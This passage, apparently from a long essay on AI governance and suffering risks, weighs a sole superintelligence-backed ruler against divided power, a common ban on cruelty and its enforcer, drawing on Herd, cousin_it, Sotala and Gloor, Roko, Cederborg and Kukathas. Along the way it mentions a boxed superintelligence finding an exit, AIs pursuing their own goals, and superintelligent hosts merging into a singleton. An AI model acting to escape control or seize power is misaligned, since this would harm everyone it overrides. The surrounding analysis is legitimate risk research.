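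Jordan Stone is much less confident that anyone could contain a lone destroyer. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025) lists ways to ruin a galaxy, including vacuum decay and self-replicating probes that hunt down every inhabited planet. Stone puts the chance that vacuum decay is physically possible at 50 per cent. He considers the probes certainly possible and gives them a 75 per cent chance of ending a galactic civilisation if somebody launched them. Even a tiny yearly risk per actor adds up over enough actors and time. Stone's sequel, *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that, for risks with no defence, 100 billion settled star systems would face 100 billion centuries' worth of risk every century.

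Two replies to Stone's first essay dispute the physics. One commenter argues that a civilisation with a Dyson swarm, a cloud of structures that captures most of a star's energy, would be almost impossible to destroy unless current physics is deeply wrong, so the risk is remote. Another points out that probes flying apart at close to the speed of light would eventually be out of reach of any catastrophe, so a catastrophe might destroy most of the future's value but not all of it. Both replies make the total loss in Forethought's model look less likely, though neither rules out the loss of a galaxy.

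Stone's remedies also show how hard it is to spread power among many holders without leaving any one of them able to cause a catastrophe. Holders could agree to cap everyone's resources below the level that a catastrophe requires, with one enforcer above the cap. But Stone admits that the enforcer might become corrupt or cause the catastrophe itself, which brings back the danger of a sole ruler. Another option is to put identical AI systems in charge of every star system, but they would all behave in much the same way, so the chance of disaster would be close to either zero or one, as it is with a single holder.

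### What changes when suffering counts

A reader who gives priority to preventing suffering cannot use Forethought's optimum unchanged. Its scale runs from the best possible future down to zero, so an empty universe and a universe full of torture get the same score. Stone thinks the most likely reason anyone would destroy a galaxy is to end vast suffering in it. Such a person would be a destroyer in Forethought's model, but not malign in the sense of wanting victims to suffer. The model needs another type, a tormentor, whose effect on the total is negative.

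Suppose first that one tormentor could impose suffering on everyone, and that 1 holder in 10,000 is a tormentor. A sole ruler drawn at random then has a 0.01 per cent chance of being one. Among 10,000 independent holders, the chance of at least one tormentor is about 63 per cent, and among 100,000 it is above 99.99 per cent. Spreading power provides no insurance in this case, because each added holder is another chance of total harm. Even if bad people are more likely to gain supreme power, that could justify only a modest division. If competition raised a sole ruler's chance of being a tormentor to 1 per cent, dividing power among up to about 100 ordinary holders would be safer than sole rule, but dividing it among more would be more dangerous.

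It is probably harder to torment everyone than to destroy everyone. Vacuum decay would kill the victims along with the person who triggered it, but a tormentor would have to overpower the other holders, keep the victims alive and hold the territory. Self-replicating machines come closest to making this possible for a single actor. Much of the evidence that one actor could destroy everyone therefore doesn't show that one could torment everyone, but even a small chance of this matters a great deal. Suppose a sole ruler has a 1 per cent chance of being a tormentor, while a divided world has 10,000 holders, of whom 1 in 10,000 is a tormentor on average. If tormentors can harm only their own share, dividing power cuts the expected harm by a factor of 100. A chance of about 1.6 per cent that a single tormentor could torment everyone would cancel that advantage.

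If harm is instead always proportional to a holder's share of power, the average harm is the same with one ruler or many, and spreading power only insures against total capture. A hundred independent holders can provide this insurance as well as a million can, because a hundred are enough to keep the malign share close to its average. Forethought's larger numbers come mostly from the search for rare bodhisattvas and from shared goods, which matter much less to someone who wants above all to prevent suffering.

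The auction in Forethought's model can also give a malign minority a share of resources far larger than its share of the holders. If tormentors want as much space as they can get, they will buy the distant galaxies that easygoers do not bid for. Suppose 10,000 holders are drawn at random from a population in which bodhisattvas, rivals and tormentors each make up 1 in 10,000. On average the tormentors then own about 32 per cent of distant space, whereas a sole ruler drawn from the same population would have a 0.01 per cent chance of being a tormentor and might well leave those galaxies alone. The tormentors' share would be lower if sadists were content with a small domain, if the vengeful wanted only particular people to suffer, or if easygoers refused to sell to such buyers. Other holders could outbid the malign only if enough of them wanted the distant galaxies or wanted to keep them out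 of malign hands.

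## The case for concentrating power to keep bad actors out

A sole ruler who disliked cruelty could forbid it everywhere for as long as the rule lasted, without having to outbid anyone. Among ten thousand independent power holders, some would almost certainly be malign, and nobody would have authority over what they did in their own domains. If the lottery in the opening example has only one winner, there is a 99 per cent chance that no malign actor will hold any power.

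The main argument for concentrating power is that a single ruler may not be malign, whereas some of many power holders will be. Under the baseline assumptions this only produces a tie, because the 1 per cent chance of total harm under a single ruler cancels the benefit. To show that concentration is better, supporters could argue that sole power makes people kinder, that malign holders can do more harm than their share of resources suggests, or that rivalry makes the other holders behave worse.

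### Herd's case for a secure ruler

The AI safety researcher Seth Herd makes all three claims in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026). Herd imagines an artificial superintelligence (ASI) that reliably does what a single person tells it. Herd thinks it fairly likely that the first very powerful AIs will follow instructions instead of acting on their own values, so whoever gives the instructions could end up with the power.

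Herd starts from the premise that most people, including most of those psychologists would class as psychopaths, are "basically good" in the modest sense that they wish others well more than they wish them ill. On this view, powerful people are somewhat worse than average, but they usually care for their children and pets, and they put more effort into beating their rivals than into tormenting anyone.

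Herd accepts that power and cruelty have gone together throughout history, but blames the struggle for power and argues that "secure power purifies". A king who lost his throne could expect torture or death, often along with his family, and frightened people behave badly. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence and no rivals would be the first in history with nothing to fear. Herd expects such a ruler to behave better at once and become a better person over decades or centuries.

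Such a ruler would also have little to gain from other people's misery. Russian nobles would have impoverished themselves by freeing their serfs, and Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the Congo for its rubber. (Herd learned about serfdom entirely by asking AI models, so that example is more an illustration than evidence.) With machines doing all the work, a ruler would have no such motive, and could make every subject richer than a king with one instruction and a negligible share of the available resources. Most people give little to strangers, but few give nothing. Herd thinks even this faint goodwill would be enough once generosity required almost no sacrifice.

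The ruler would also have time and good advice. Herd expects that critics would call the ruler a tyrant and a buffoon, and that the ruler would ask the AI whether they had a point. A superintelligence would be too competent to flatter by accident, so a ruler who wanted flattery would have to order it and would remember doing so. Herd also doubts that people, even vengeful ones, can hold a grudge for centuries. In Herd's view, most people would eventually settle on something like "libertarian utilitarianism", leaving others free and well off while keeping plenty of resources for their own pet projects. But Herd concedes that leaders collect sycophants, double down on bad decisions and avoid people who raise painful questions, and that these habits could lead a ruler to order the flattery.

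### Why Herd fears wide access more

Herd worries about a world in which many people control AI that can invent new weapons or build still stronger AI, and compares such AI to "a gun that can turn into a nuke". An attacker would need only one weapon that worked, so defenders would have to be able to counter every possible weapon. Whoever struck first might win outright, so competition would favour the most vicious. Preventing this would require close surveillance of every site with enough computers or machine tools, and whoever ran the surveillance would then have the concentrated power that wide access was supposed to avoid. Herd hopes that several parties might run it jointly, using encryption and publicly verifiable AIs, but finds existing proposals inadequate. Herd does not apply the argument to today's models, and thinks wide access to them probably makes the world safer.

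Most of the weapons on Herd's list, such as tailored viruses and redirected asteroids, would kill people and not torment them. For someone focused on suffering, the more important danger is that a war among many holders would end with one winner, chosen for ruthlessness. Suppose that malign actors would hold 1 per cent of a stable divided world, that a sole ruler who took power without such a war would have a 5 per cent chance of being malign, and that the winner of the war would have a 20 per cent chance. If c is the probability that the divided world collapses into war, its expected malign share is:

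(1 − c) × 1% + c × 20%

This exceeds 5 per cent once c, the probability of collapse, is above about 21 per cent. With these invented numbers, someone who thought collapse more likely than that would do better to accept a sole ruler at the start.

That conclusion depends on finding a ruler without a fight. Hadshar points out that the prospect of total power could raise the stakes of competition and push powerful people into risky and hostile moves. If the contest to become sole ruler selects for ruthlessness as strongly as the war would, the 5 per cent in the example should also be 20 per cent, and concentrating power early has no advantage.

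### What the estimates imply

Herd puts the chance of a good to very good outcome at 90 to 99 per cent if one person gains control of a superintelligence and keeps it for as long as they want. For the people most likely to gain control, Herd puts the chance of a truly horrible ruler, someone exceptionally sadistic or lacking in empathy, at 1 to 10 per cent. Such a ruler would bring about an s-risk.

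Herd stresses that these figures are very uncertain and does not consider concentration safe. Herd sees it as the least bad of the options that seem practical, and thinks slowing down or pausing AI development would be better. Without the danger of an AI that pursues its own goals, Herd would be undecided between concentrated and widespread control. Each additional developer is another chance to build such an AI, so part of the argument is about keeping AI under control rather than which humans should control it.

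People who give priority to suffering should be careful with the higher estimate. Herd uses "good" to mean, roughly, an outcome with high total approval from the beings who live in it and from thoughtful people today. The future that Gloor counts as an s-risk because 1 per cent of its people suffer greatly might easily meet that definition.

The lower estimate causes a bigger problem for Herd's conclusion. In reply to a commenter, Herd guessed that less than 1 per cent of humanity is plainly sadistic towards most sentient beings, but added that such people are over-represented in positions of power. If that is right and sadists are the main malign actors, q is between 1 and 10 per cent, while a wide and equal division of power would put m below 1 per cent. Under the baseline model, dividing power would then be better at every exchange rate. Herd's case for a sole ruler therefore has to rest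 on the claim that a divided world would be violent or unstable, not on the ruler's character.

### cousin_it's reply

Herd's essay came from a debate with a writer who uses the name cousin_it. They exchanged drafts privately for about a month, each strengthening their own statement in response to the other's. After about ten rounds they still disagreed, and they published both statements.

cousin_it argues that we already know a good deal about large imbalances of power, and that subjects have usually fared worse when power was more absolute and less accountable. Leopold II was good to the Belgians and horrible to the Congolese at the same time. The ruler was the same, so cousin_it attributes the difference to how much power he had over each group. Herd attributes it to rubber. cousin_it anticipates this answer and points out that the early United States did not need the labour of Native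 Americans, which did not save them. Herd replies that the United States wanted their land, whereas the ruler of many galaxies would not need anyone's.

Even a ruler with resources to spare might not spend them on the people who already exist. cousin_it suggests that such a ruler could create new people to favour, or keep some of the existing people and discard the rest. A ruler who did want to help everyone might impose an ideology on them, for example by forcing gay people into conversion therapy. cousin_it doesn't expect a wise AI adviser to prevent any of this, because rulers want yes-men. An AI that agreed with everything would let the ruler become self-important and come to see other people as less real.

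On weapons, cousin_it argues that threatening the whole world will remain difficult because defences improve along with attacks. For example, an AI in one basement can find the cure for a virus made in another. Herd considers this a bet that every weapon anyone invents will have a workable defence. cousin_it grants that someone might build a basement machine that triggers vacuum decay, but thinks the danger from overlords is far more certain.

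Herd later said that he and cousin_it had mostly been making separate points. cousin_it was warning against putting an elite in charge of transformative AI, and Herd was warning against giving everyone an AI capable of taking over the world. The two warnings are compatible. Herd and cousin_it would both prefer that nobody built a superintelligence, or that it acted on human values and not on one person's orders.

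They still disagree about how risky a sole ruler would be, partly because they make different assumptions about scarcity. Herd thinks that even 1 per cent of a vastly larger economy would give everyone more than they have ever had. cousin_it replies that competition can use up any amount of resources, and that overlords who spend theirs on ordinary people will lose to those who don't. That reply is strong if there are a handful of rival overlords, but much weaker in the case Herd has in mind, where one ruler has no rivals.

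### Does safety make people kinder?

The claim that secure power improves people drew the most criticism. One commenter argued that comfort makes people complacent, and that people usually grow morally because hardship or discontent forces them to. A ruler who could have any pleasure on request would have to want moral growth for its own sake. The commenter imagined a three-year-old who gets everything they ask for and faces a challenge only when they ask for one, and doubted that the child would grow into even a fairly good person.

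The same commenter argued that even an immortal ruler might never choose moral growth, because they might first make some other request, such as a strange change to their own mind, that ended their interest in it. If the ruler has a small daily chance e of choosing growth and a small daily chance d of closing off the possibility for good, the probability that growth comes first is e/(e + d), even if the ruler lives forever. If d is three times as large as e, that probability is 25 per cent.

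Herd answered that the ruler does not need to become a better person. In Herd's view, someone who cares about other people's wellbeing even slightly more than he or she wants them to suffer can tell the AI to make life better for everyone and leave the details to it. The case then depends less on speculation about centuries of reflection, but it is also left without the hope that a bad ruler will reform over time.

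Another critic, commenting on Herd's essay, was not reassured that past rulers had mostly hurt people for profit or sexual pleasure rather than out of pure sadism. The critic thought someone who will ruin another person's life for a slight benefit is dangerous enough. Herd replied that most powerful people have more empathy than sadism, and that nobody will need to exploit others for profit when a superintelligence can outproduce them all. This answers the worry about profit better than the worry about pleasure. Abundance makes cruelty as easy as generosity, so a ruler who was slightly amused by a game whose characters could suffer would give up almost nothing by playing it. Whether the characters suffered would depend on how much the ruler cared about them compared with the fun.

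*AI centralization and the One Ring* offers a rival account of how power corrupts. It argues that people behave decently largely because they depend on, and are influenced by, others with similar power. Great power corrupts by shielding its holder from that pressure, so perfectly secure power would be the most corrupting kind. The essay accepts that some people might remain benevolent dictators indefinitely, but says it is hard to tell. Herd's theory and this one fit much of the same history, because past rulers were both frightened and shielded from criticism. The theories make opposite predictions about a ruler who is shielded but not frightened, and no such ruler has ever existed.

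Removing a ruler's fear of losing power would weaken some motives for cruelty more than others. Hadshar accepts that leaders who were certain to stay in power would have no rational reason to torture dissidents, but notes that spite and fanaticism would remain. Such leaders would also have no incentive to look after other people when this became inconvenient. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) suggests that someone who seized the world might behave more morally once they were secure, but also that humans are more likely than AIs to do evil out of sadism or revenge. Secure power would thus mainly improve rulers who had been cruel for practical reasons, whereas a malign actor, as defined here, wants the suffering itself. Herd similarly says that reflection makes a person's values more coherent, which is very bad if the values were bad to begin with.

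### A small group in place of one ruler

Herd thinks one superintelligence would probably be safer under a small cooperative group than under a single person, and safer still if the public directed the group democratically. The AI would act on a rough average of the members' wishes, so one sadist among several ordinary people would normally have too little influence to set its goals. The world would still have one authority and no arms race.

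Majority voting protects well against malign people when they are rare, as in Madison's large republic. If each of nine members independently has a 5 per cent chance of being malign, the chance of a malign majority is about 1 in 30,000. But if the nine divide the universe into equal territories and rule one each, there is a 37 per cent chance that at least one territory has a malign ruler, and the expected share of the universe under malign rule is still 5 per cent. The members therefore lose the protection of majority voting if they agree not to interfere in one another's territories.

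Averaging protects less well than voting because it counts how strongly each person feels. Suppose we score each member's concern for strangers from +1, for an intense desire to prevent their suffering, to −1, for an equally intense desire to cause it. Eight mildly kind members at +0.1 and one sadist at −1 have an average of about −0.02, so the AI would cause suffering. If the eight were at +0.2, the average would be about +0.07. Herd's argument for a sole ruler relies on goodwill that may be very weak, and a single intense sadist could outweigh it. A group could avoid this by letting any member veto cruelty.

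Herd adds the condition that the AI must prevent members from gaining by struggling for power, since otherwise the most ruthless member might push out the rest. The members also need to differ from one another. In Forethought's example, this is more likely if AI company staff and government officials seize power together than if either group does so alone.

### Superintelligence as a cure

Sotala and Gloor's case for central control relies on a superintelligence rather than a good human ruler. They argue that a superintelligence with the right values could prevent almost any outcome if it established itself as a singleton, and that one that shared human values should try to do so to prevent outcomes full of suffering. As an example of what might happen without a singleton, they imagine an AI whose creators tell it to give every living person a planet or galaxy, with no rules about what goes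 on there. Some owners would almost certainly use theirs for widespread cruelty. They might keep criminals alive forever to punish them, own slaves whose injuries always healed, or run war games full of sentient characters.

But Sotala and Gloor are just as concerned that a superintelligence could itself cause suffering. An AI that cared only about humans might build vast numbers of digital workers that could feel pain. Even an AI that valued all happiness might do so if this sped up the colonisation of space, because by one estimate each second of delay loses 10^14 potential lives. An AI that got human values almost right could be worse than one that got them completely wrong. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause "improper" dreams. An AI that gave such values too much weight could cause a great deal of pain.

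They see more hope in giving an AI goals that merely keep it from causing vast suffering, which should be much easier than teaching it everything that humans value. Developers could add such a goal as a fallback in case the main one failed. But if several superintelligences existed, the others could threaten to create suffering to control the one that wanted to reduce it. A singleton would have no rivals to make such threats. For someone focused on suffering, this is one of the best arguments for sole control, and it does not depend on power making anyone kinder.

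### Would a benign ruler ban cruelty and keep the ban?

All of these arguments assume that a ruler who is not malign would stop other people from being cruel. Let s be the probability that such a ruler bans cruelty effectively. Suppose that otherwise the ruler leaves everyone free to run their own territory, so malign actors end up with the same share, m, as in a divided world. The expected malign share under sole rule is then:

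q + (1 − q)(1 − s)m

If malign actors would hold only a small share of a divided world, concentrating power reduces expected cruelty only if the chance of a malign ruler is less than about that share multiplied by the chance that a benign ruler would ban cruelty. For example, if malign actors would hold 1 per cent of a divided world and a benign ruler had an even chance of banning cruelty, the chance of a malign ruler would have to be below about 0.5 per cent. Herd's most optimistic figure for a truly horrible ruler is 1 per cent, which is above that limit.

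A ban on torturing humans seems likely, because nearly everyone would approve and the ruler would lose nothing by it. A ban that covered all victims is less likely. A ruler with libertarian views might treat the digital minds on someone's computer as that person's property. Herd lists as one risk of sole rule that a basically good ruler might never recognise that sentient AIs matter morally, even with nothing to gain from the mistake. A ruler might also exempt the punishment of wrongdoers from the ban.

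The ruler would also have to stay benign. With a 0.1 per cent chance per century of permanently turning malign, a ruler would have a 37 per cent chance of still being benign after a thousand centuries. Power holders in a divided world could turn malign too, and if each did so at the same rate, the expected share of malign holders would grow just as fast. Moral drift therefore counts against sole rule only if a ruler without equals is more likely to turn cruel, as *AI centralization and the One Ring* would suggest, and it counts in favour of sole rule if Herd is right about security.

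Herd doubts that secure rulers would commit themselves to a fixed set of ethics, because that would mean giving up freedom. Without such a commitment, a bad ruler could improve, but a good one could also repeal a ban on cruelty. If other people could force the ruler to keep the ban, the ruler would no longer have sole power. The ruler could instead entrust the ban to an AI that nobody could overrule, but after that, preventing cruelty would no longer require a sole ruler.

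## The case for shared power under a common ban on cruelty

A *common ban* is a rule against cruelty that binds every power holder in an otherwise pluralistic future. Thousands or millions of holders would keep lasting shares of the world's resources and use them as they liked, except that nobody could torture. With an enforcer that had authority over cruelty and nothing else, the world might not have to choose between one ruler and many. Supporters of the ban have to explain how anyone could write the rule, detect breaches and stop them without creating the sort of ruler they wanted to avoid.

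### Private utopias and private hells

*The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024) suggests giving every human a separate personal utopia. An AI advocate would work out what each person would want after learning more and thinking longer, and build a world to match. Some critics object that libertarian plans like this one would let owners run hells on their own property.

The ELYSIUM plan includes a ban. Roko quotes a baseline rule of "no unwanted torture, even if the torturer enjoys it", along with rules to stop people from using their utopias as weapons. These rules make ELYSIUM safer than the lawless private galaxies that worried Sotala and Gloor.

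Thomas Cederborg, replying to Roko, argued that such rules would fail even with perfect enforcement. He imagines Bob, who doesn't want to hurt anyone but wants an ethical AI to build his utopia and believes that an ethical AI must punish heretics. Steve, who lives elsewhere, is a heretic. The rules allow Bob's AI to create only minds that enthusiastically consent to their own creation, and forbid it to torture them. So the AI designs OldSteve, a version of Steve who believes he has a duty to exist and whose own mind makes him suffer horribly. Because OldSteve consents and nobody tortures him, the rules let the AI make as many copies of him as it likes. This horrifies Steve, who regards OldSteve as himself.

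A better rule could close this loophole, but Cederborg thinks a sufficiently clever AI would find another, just as a superintelligence in a box would find an exit that its human builders had missed. Cederborg would rather not create AIs that want to hurt people, and would give each person influence over the preferences that any powerful AI adopts about them. That would protect Steve, but it would do less for a victim whom a tormentor creates later, because that victim would have had no influence when the AI adopted its preferences.

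Roko replied that loopholes matter only if the private AIs are far more capable than the AIs that police them. Roko also suggested a "cosmic block" that would hide Steve's existence from Bob's AI, but conceded that the AI could still create and mistreat someone very similar to Steve.

Cederborg's argument is strong against a fixed list of forbidden acts that machines apply literally. It is weaker against an enforcer that is as clever as the private AIs and could judge each new trick by the purpose of the ban, though an enforcer with that much discretion is harder to confine to a narrow task. Even a ban with loopholes could prevent a lot of suffering, because most cruelty would be much cruder than the OldSteve case.

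### Writing the rule

The holders could write the ban themselves before they divide the resources, perhaps through the AI-assisted negotiation that Roko suggests. Most would give up nothing they wanted. Malign holders would object, and their bargaining power would depend on what happened if the talks failed. Cederborg points out that an earlier scheme, in which the fallback was rule by a randomly chosen person, gave a strong advantage to people who value hurting others, because everyone else would concede a great deal to avoid even a small chance of living under such a person. A fallback that gave holdouts no resources would remove this advantage, but someone would already need the power to impose it.

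The ban's wording matters too. One definition of torture in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is the intentional infliction of extreme physical suffering on a non-consenting, defenceless person. A ban based on this definition would allow extreme mental suffering, which the same entry accepts can be as bad as torture or worse. It would allow the creation of OldSteve, who consents, and it might not cover animals or digital minds that don't count as persons. It would also allow an owner to make digital workers suffer as a by-product, because the suffering would be unintentional. According to a later version of the entry, philosophers also dispute how extreme the suffering has to be.

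A ban could instead be defined by what the victims experience. *We should prevent the creation of artificial sentience* quotes a proposal by Bostrom and Carl Shulman that digital minds should spend an overwhelming portion of their time above a "zero point" of wellbeing and no time far below it. The essay goes further, proposing to outlaw any time below zero. Bostrom and Shulman's limit on time far below zero is the better model for a common ban, because a law against every bad moment would cover boredom and disappointment and give inspectors a reason to interfere almost everywhere.

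Nobody yet has a reliable way to tell whether a digital system feels anything. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has argued for a 50-year moratorium on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. That would spare regulators from measuring suffering, but it would also prevent happy digital lives. *We should prevent the creation of artificial sentience* adds that careful laboratories might obey while the least ethical ones carried on. A company that suspected it had created a sentient system might also, for fear of punishment, hide its suspicion and do nothing to improve the system's life.

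A ban on suffering would create the same temptation to hide mistakes, which is a reason to be lenient with owners who report themselves. A sadist might accept almost any fine, so the penalty for deliberate torture should be loss of the computers that make it possible. An enforcer could stop any suffering in a program at once by pausing it, then revive the victims later in better conditions. Making offenders suffer in return would defeat the purpose of the ban, though many people would probably want it.

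### Hosts and tenants

Enforcement would be easier if people rented their computing power. In one proposal, superintelligent hosts would own the hardware and lease parts of it to people and weaker AIs. Tenants could run almost anything, but the host could see what they ran and would refuse to run torture. It could also charge less for computations it approved of, and tenants who disliked the terms could move to another host. Nobody could secretly develop a weapon or a rival superintelligence, because no unsupervised hardware would exist.

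This amounts to total surveillance. Defenders expect it to be benign because the hosts would have no use for their tenants' labour and so no reason to exploit them. But the hosts could still be malicious, as could Herd's secure ruler.

The freedom to move protects tenants from a bad host, but it also lets a sadist look for a permissive one. A single host that allowed torture could defeat the ban, so the hosts would have to enforce it on one another. Sceptics doubt that several superintelligences could trust each other for long. People cooperate partly because they need help and partly because they like having friends, while an AI can copy itself when it needs help and may not care about company. If cooperation broke down, one host might conquer the rest. Hosts that kept cooperating would together form a singleton in Bostrom's wide sense.

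### Computations that nobody can read

Encryption could keep a host from knowing what its own machines were running. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer process data without decrypting it. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, explains in *Homomorphic encryption (HE)* that whoever decrypts the output gets the same result as if the computation had used the original data. Kun writes in *Frequently Asked Questions about FHE* that a service answering an encrypted query cannot see the query without breaking the encryption.

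jessicata (2025) argues in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* that if digital computers can be conscious, so can homomorphically encrypted versions of them, which run without being decrypted. If so, a host could torture minds in a computation that looks like meaningless numbers from outside.

Hosts could refuse encrypted work, but cryptography "rearranges power" (Rogaway, 2015), and without it hosts could read every tenant's plans, including any plan to resist them.

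In principle, tenants could also prove mathematically that their programs obey the ban, without revealing anything else. This would require an exact mathematical definition of suffering, which nobody has. If such proofs were possible, tenants with plainly harmless programs would gladly supply them, which would make those who refused look worse. The next most respectable tenants would then want to supply proofs too, and so on, until few but the worst still refused. Some innocent tenants might also refuse, however, out of fear of attackers.

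A more ingenious solution would run the inspector inside the encryption. In some encryption schemes, anyone can encrypt data with the tenant's public key, so the host could encrypt a copy of an inspecting AI and run it on the tenant's hidden world. The inspector could stop any cruelty it found there without the host learning what had happened. But the inspector would have to recognise a mind in an unfamiliar format, and the tenant might have hidden that mind under a second layer of encryption.

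Kun notes that adding and multiplying encrypted values is usually more complicated than ordinary arithmetic, so a secret torturer could fit fewer victims on the same computer. Encryption would therefore weaken a ban without making it useless. The simplest remedy is to refuse encrypted work, but this is also the remedy that gives the enforcer the most power.

### Kukathas against the enforcer

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas would rather tolerate some local oppression than create a power strong enough to end it. In *The Liberal Archipelago*, Kukathas (2003) describes a free society as an archipelago of competing and overlapping jurisdictions with no hierarchy among them. Norton (2003), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, explains that the islands are associations whose members may live by illiberal rules. The society as a whole is liberal because people can form islands and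 leave them.

An earlier article, Kukathas (2001), sets out the choice most clearly, with two imaginary societies that both condemn aggression. In the Federation of Liberty, groups may not attack one another, but nobody may use force to intervene in another group's affairs. Some groups might hold people captive or even keep slaves. Other groups may shelter anyone who escapes, but they may not break in to free those who remain. A captive could appoint an outsider to defend them, but the outsider would have no right to search the premises for captives who had been unable to ask for help.

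In the Union of Liberty, the ban on aggression also applies inside every group. The Union therefore needs a court with the final say on what the rule means and who may use force to uphold it. Kukathas thinks powerful groups are more than likely to capture that court, and that a power created to do good may not do it. He points out that the most libertarian constitution the world had known tried to reconcile freedom with slavery. He finds neither the Union nor the Federation attractive, but prefers the Federation.

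Slavery in the American South also counts against the case for pluralism. Jacob Levy accepts it as an example in Liberty Matters (2016), where he agrees that pluralism does not always favour liberty. Southern autonomy protected the slaveholders, and the central government had to fight a war to defeat them.

Critics of Kukathas mostly deny that a right to leave is enough. In *Theoretical Foundations of Multiculturalism*, Kukathas reports Brian Barry's view that groups may depart from liberal norms only if they are fully voluntary associations of free adults. Susan Okin objected that women and girls are often the least able to leave, because of poor schooling, early marriage and an upbringing that makes any other life hard to imagine. According to Parekh's *Varied Moral World*, she was also sympathetic to the stricter demand that minorities organise themselves along liberal lines.

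Norton accepts illiberal associations but insists that members must have a realistic option to leave, which requires education and another way to make a living. Norton would have the state intervene for children and others who cannot make informed choices. Without either safeguard, the archipelago could become a "mosaic of tyrannies", a phrase Kukathas quotes. Kukathas answers that states have a poor record of intervention. Norton thinks this record calls for caution but does not rule out intervention.

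A right to leave does not help a victim whom a tormentor creates in captivity. Such a mind might not know that other places exist, and its owner could have designed it never to want to leave. The writer Scott Alexander faced a similar problem with abused children in his fictional archipelago, as Roko recalls in the discussion of *The ELYSIUM Proposal*. Alexander's solution was a central government that enforces strict laws on child-rearing and teaches every child about the other communities and how to join them. To do the same for digital minds, an inspector would need access to every new one, which the Federation forbids. Somebody would also have to supply the computing power that the refugees needed to stay alive.

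Kukathas is therefore least convincing about the victims who matter most here. Tolerating strict religious communities is very different from tolerating the torture of captives who never chose to join. But his worry that someone could capture the enforcer still stands. An enforcer must be able to look everywhere to find every torture chamber, and must be able to overpower the owner to close one, so whoever seized control of it could rule everyone. Designers could separate the inspectors from the force that acts on their reports, or require several independent enforcers to agree. But if their decision must be unanimous, one malign enforcer can block a rescue.

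### When a majority bans too much

An enforcer that nobody captures could still do damage by faithfully enforcing bad laws. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* that a majority could ban things it doesn't especially value but a minority values highly. Digital minds are a likely example. In a Sentience Institute survey cited in *We should prevent the creation of artificial sentience*, 69 per cent of respondents supported a global ban on developing sentience in robots and AIs. Under such a ban, people who wanted to fill distant galaxies with happy digital minds would lose nearly everything they hoped for, while most others would hardly notice. A highly downside-focused person might not mind this loss, but the people facing it would have a strong motive to oppose the enforcer or take it over.

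Roko expects people to haggle over what rights they have in one another's utopias, and admits to having no fully satisfactory answer. One idea for discouraging interference was to let anyone stop a computation by surrendering as many resources as it would use, after which both sets of resources would be destroyed. Cederborg replied that this would not deter people with modest needs. If everyone had equal resources, a 55 per cent majority could wipe out the other 45 per cent by giving up as many resources as the minority had. The majority would keep 10 per cent of the original total, which might be all it wanted. It could also threaten to do this.

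A narrow ban, fixed in advance, avoids most of this problem. The power holders could agree to forbid extreme involuntary suffering and to bar any later majority from extending the ban. Few things that minorities value require anyone to be in agony, although a faithful simulation of a medieval war might. Roko expects many people to want a utopia full of others who rank below them, and a narrow ban would allow that unless the subordinates were in agony.

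But a fixed rule preserves the mistakes of the people who wrote it. If they wrongly assumed that a type of digital mind could not suffer, the ban might never protect it. The holders could fix the ban's aim and let the enforcer revise its view of which beings can suffer as evidence accumulates. A majority that disliked a minority's project might still try to persuade the enforcer that the project involved suffering, but the opening for abuse would be smaller.

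### How safe the enforcer would have to be

In the toy model, a successful ban lowers b_P, the suffering that malign holders cause per unit of resources in a divided world. It also adds a risk that a malign actor will capture the enforcer and rule everything. Let f be the fraction of the malign minority's harm that the ban prevents, and let x be the probability of malign capture. If a divided world without an enforcer carries no risk of total capture, the expected suffering is:

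Without a ban: m·b_P

With a ban: (1 − x)(1 − f)m·b_P + x·b_S

When the malign share is small, the ban reduces expected suffering if x, the chance of malign capture, is less than roughly f·m·b_P/b_S, which is the harm the ban would prevent divided by the harm a malign ruler of everything would do.

Suppose, for illustration, that malign actors hold 1 per cent of resources, that the ban prevents 90 per cent of the harm they would do, and that b_P and b_S are both 1. Expected suffering is then 0.01 without the ban. With the ban, it falls to about 0.006 if the capture risk is 0.5 per cent, but rises to about 0.021 if the risk is 2 per cent. The ban makes no difference to expected suffering at a capture risk of about 0.9 per cent.

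If malign power holders control a larger share of resources, the ban is worth having even with an enforcer that is more likely to be captured. In the earlier auction example, tormentors ended up with about 32 per cent of distant space. If they held that share of all resources and the other numbers stayed the same, the ban would be worth having up to about a 30 per cent chance of the enforcer being captured.

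The calculation may overstate the risk of having an enforcer, because a divided world without one could also fall to a malign conqueror. An enforcer strong enough to stop torture could probably stop many conquests, so x should be the increase in the risk of malign rule from having an enforcer, which could even be negative. The calculation also omits some possible harms. The ban might wrongly prohibit valuable things, and callous captors might cause suffering without wanting it.

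Kukathas predicts that powerful groups would capture the enforcer, but this does not settle the matter either, because most captors might not be malign. If the chance of capture were 50 per cent and 1 per cent of captors were malign, x would be 0.5 per cent, and the ban in the first example would still reduce expected suffering if the other captors kept it in force. If 5 per cent of captors were malign, x would be 2.5 per cent, and the holders would do better without an enforcer.

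## How likely a sole ruler is to be malign

The value of a common ban depends partly on what share of the people who might capture its enforcer are malign, and the choice between one ruler and many power holders depends on much the same figure. Nobody has ever ruled the whole world, so we can't measure that share from past world rulers. The next best method is to estimate how common malign people are in general, and then how much more common they are among people who win great power.

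Let p be the malign share of the people who might plausibly end up in charge. Let a be the advantage of malign candidates, meaning how many times as likely each of them is to win as any other candidate. The probability that a sole ruler is malign is then:

q = a·p/(a·p + 1 − p)

If 1 per cent of candidates are malign and have no advantage, q is 1 per cent. q rises to about 5 per cent if a is 5 and about 17 per cent if a is 20. Psychologists have measured traits related to p, but there is much less evidence about a, and most of it comes from history.

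### The dark tetrad

Psychologists often describe malevolent personalities with four traits, known as the *dark tetrad*. In Althaus and Baumann's summary, Machiavellian people manipulate and deceive others for their own ends and are indifferent to morality. Narcissists have an inflated sense of their own importance and need a great deal of admiration. Psychopaths are bold, callous and impulsive, and feel little empathy or guilt. Sadists take pleasure in other people's pain. People with one of these traits tend to have the others, so some researchers propose a single "dark factor" behind them. The traits come in degrees, so the number of psychopaths or narcissists in a population depends on the cutoff researchers choose.

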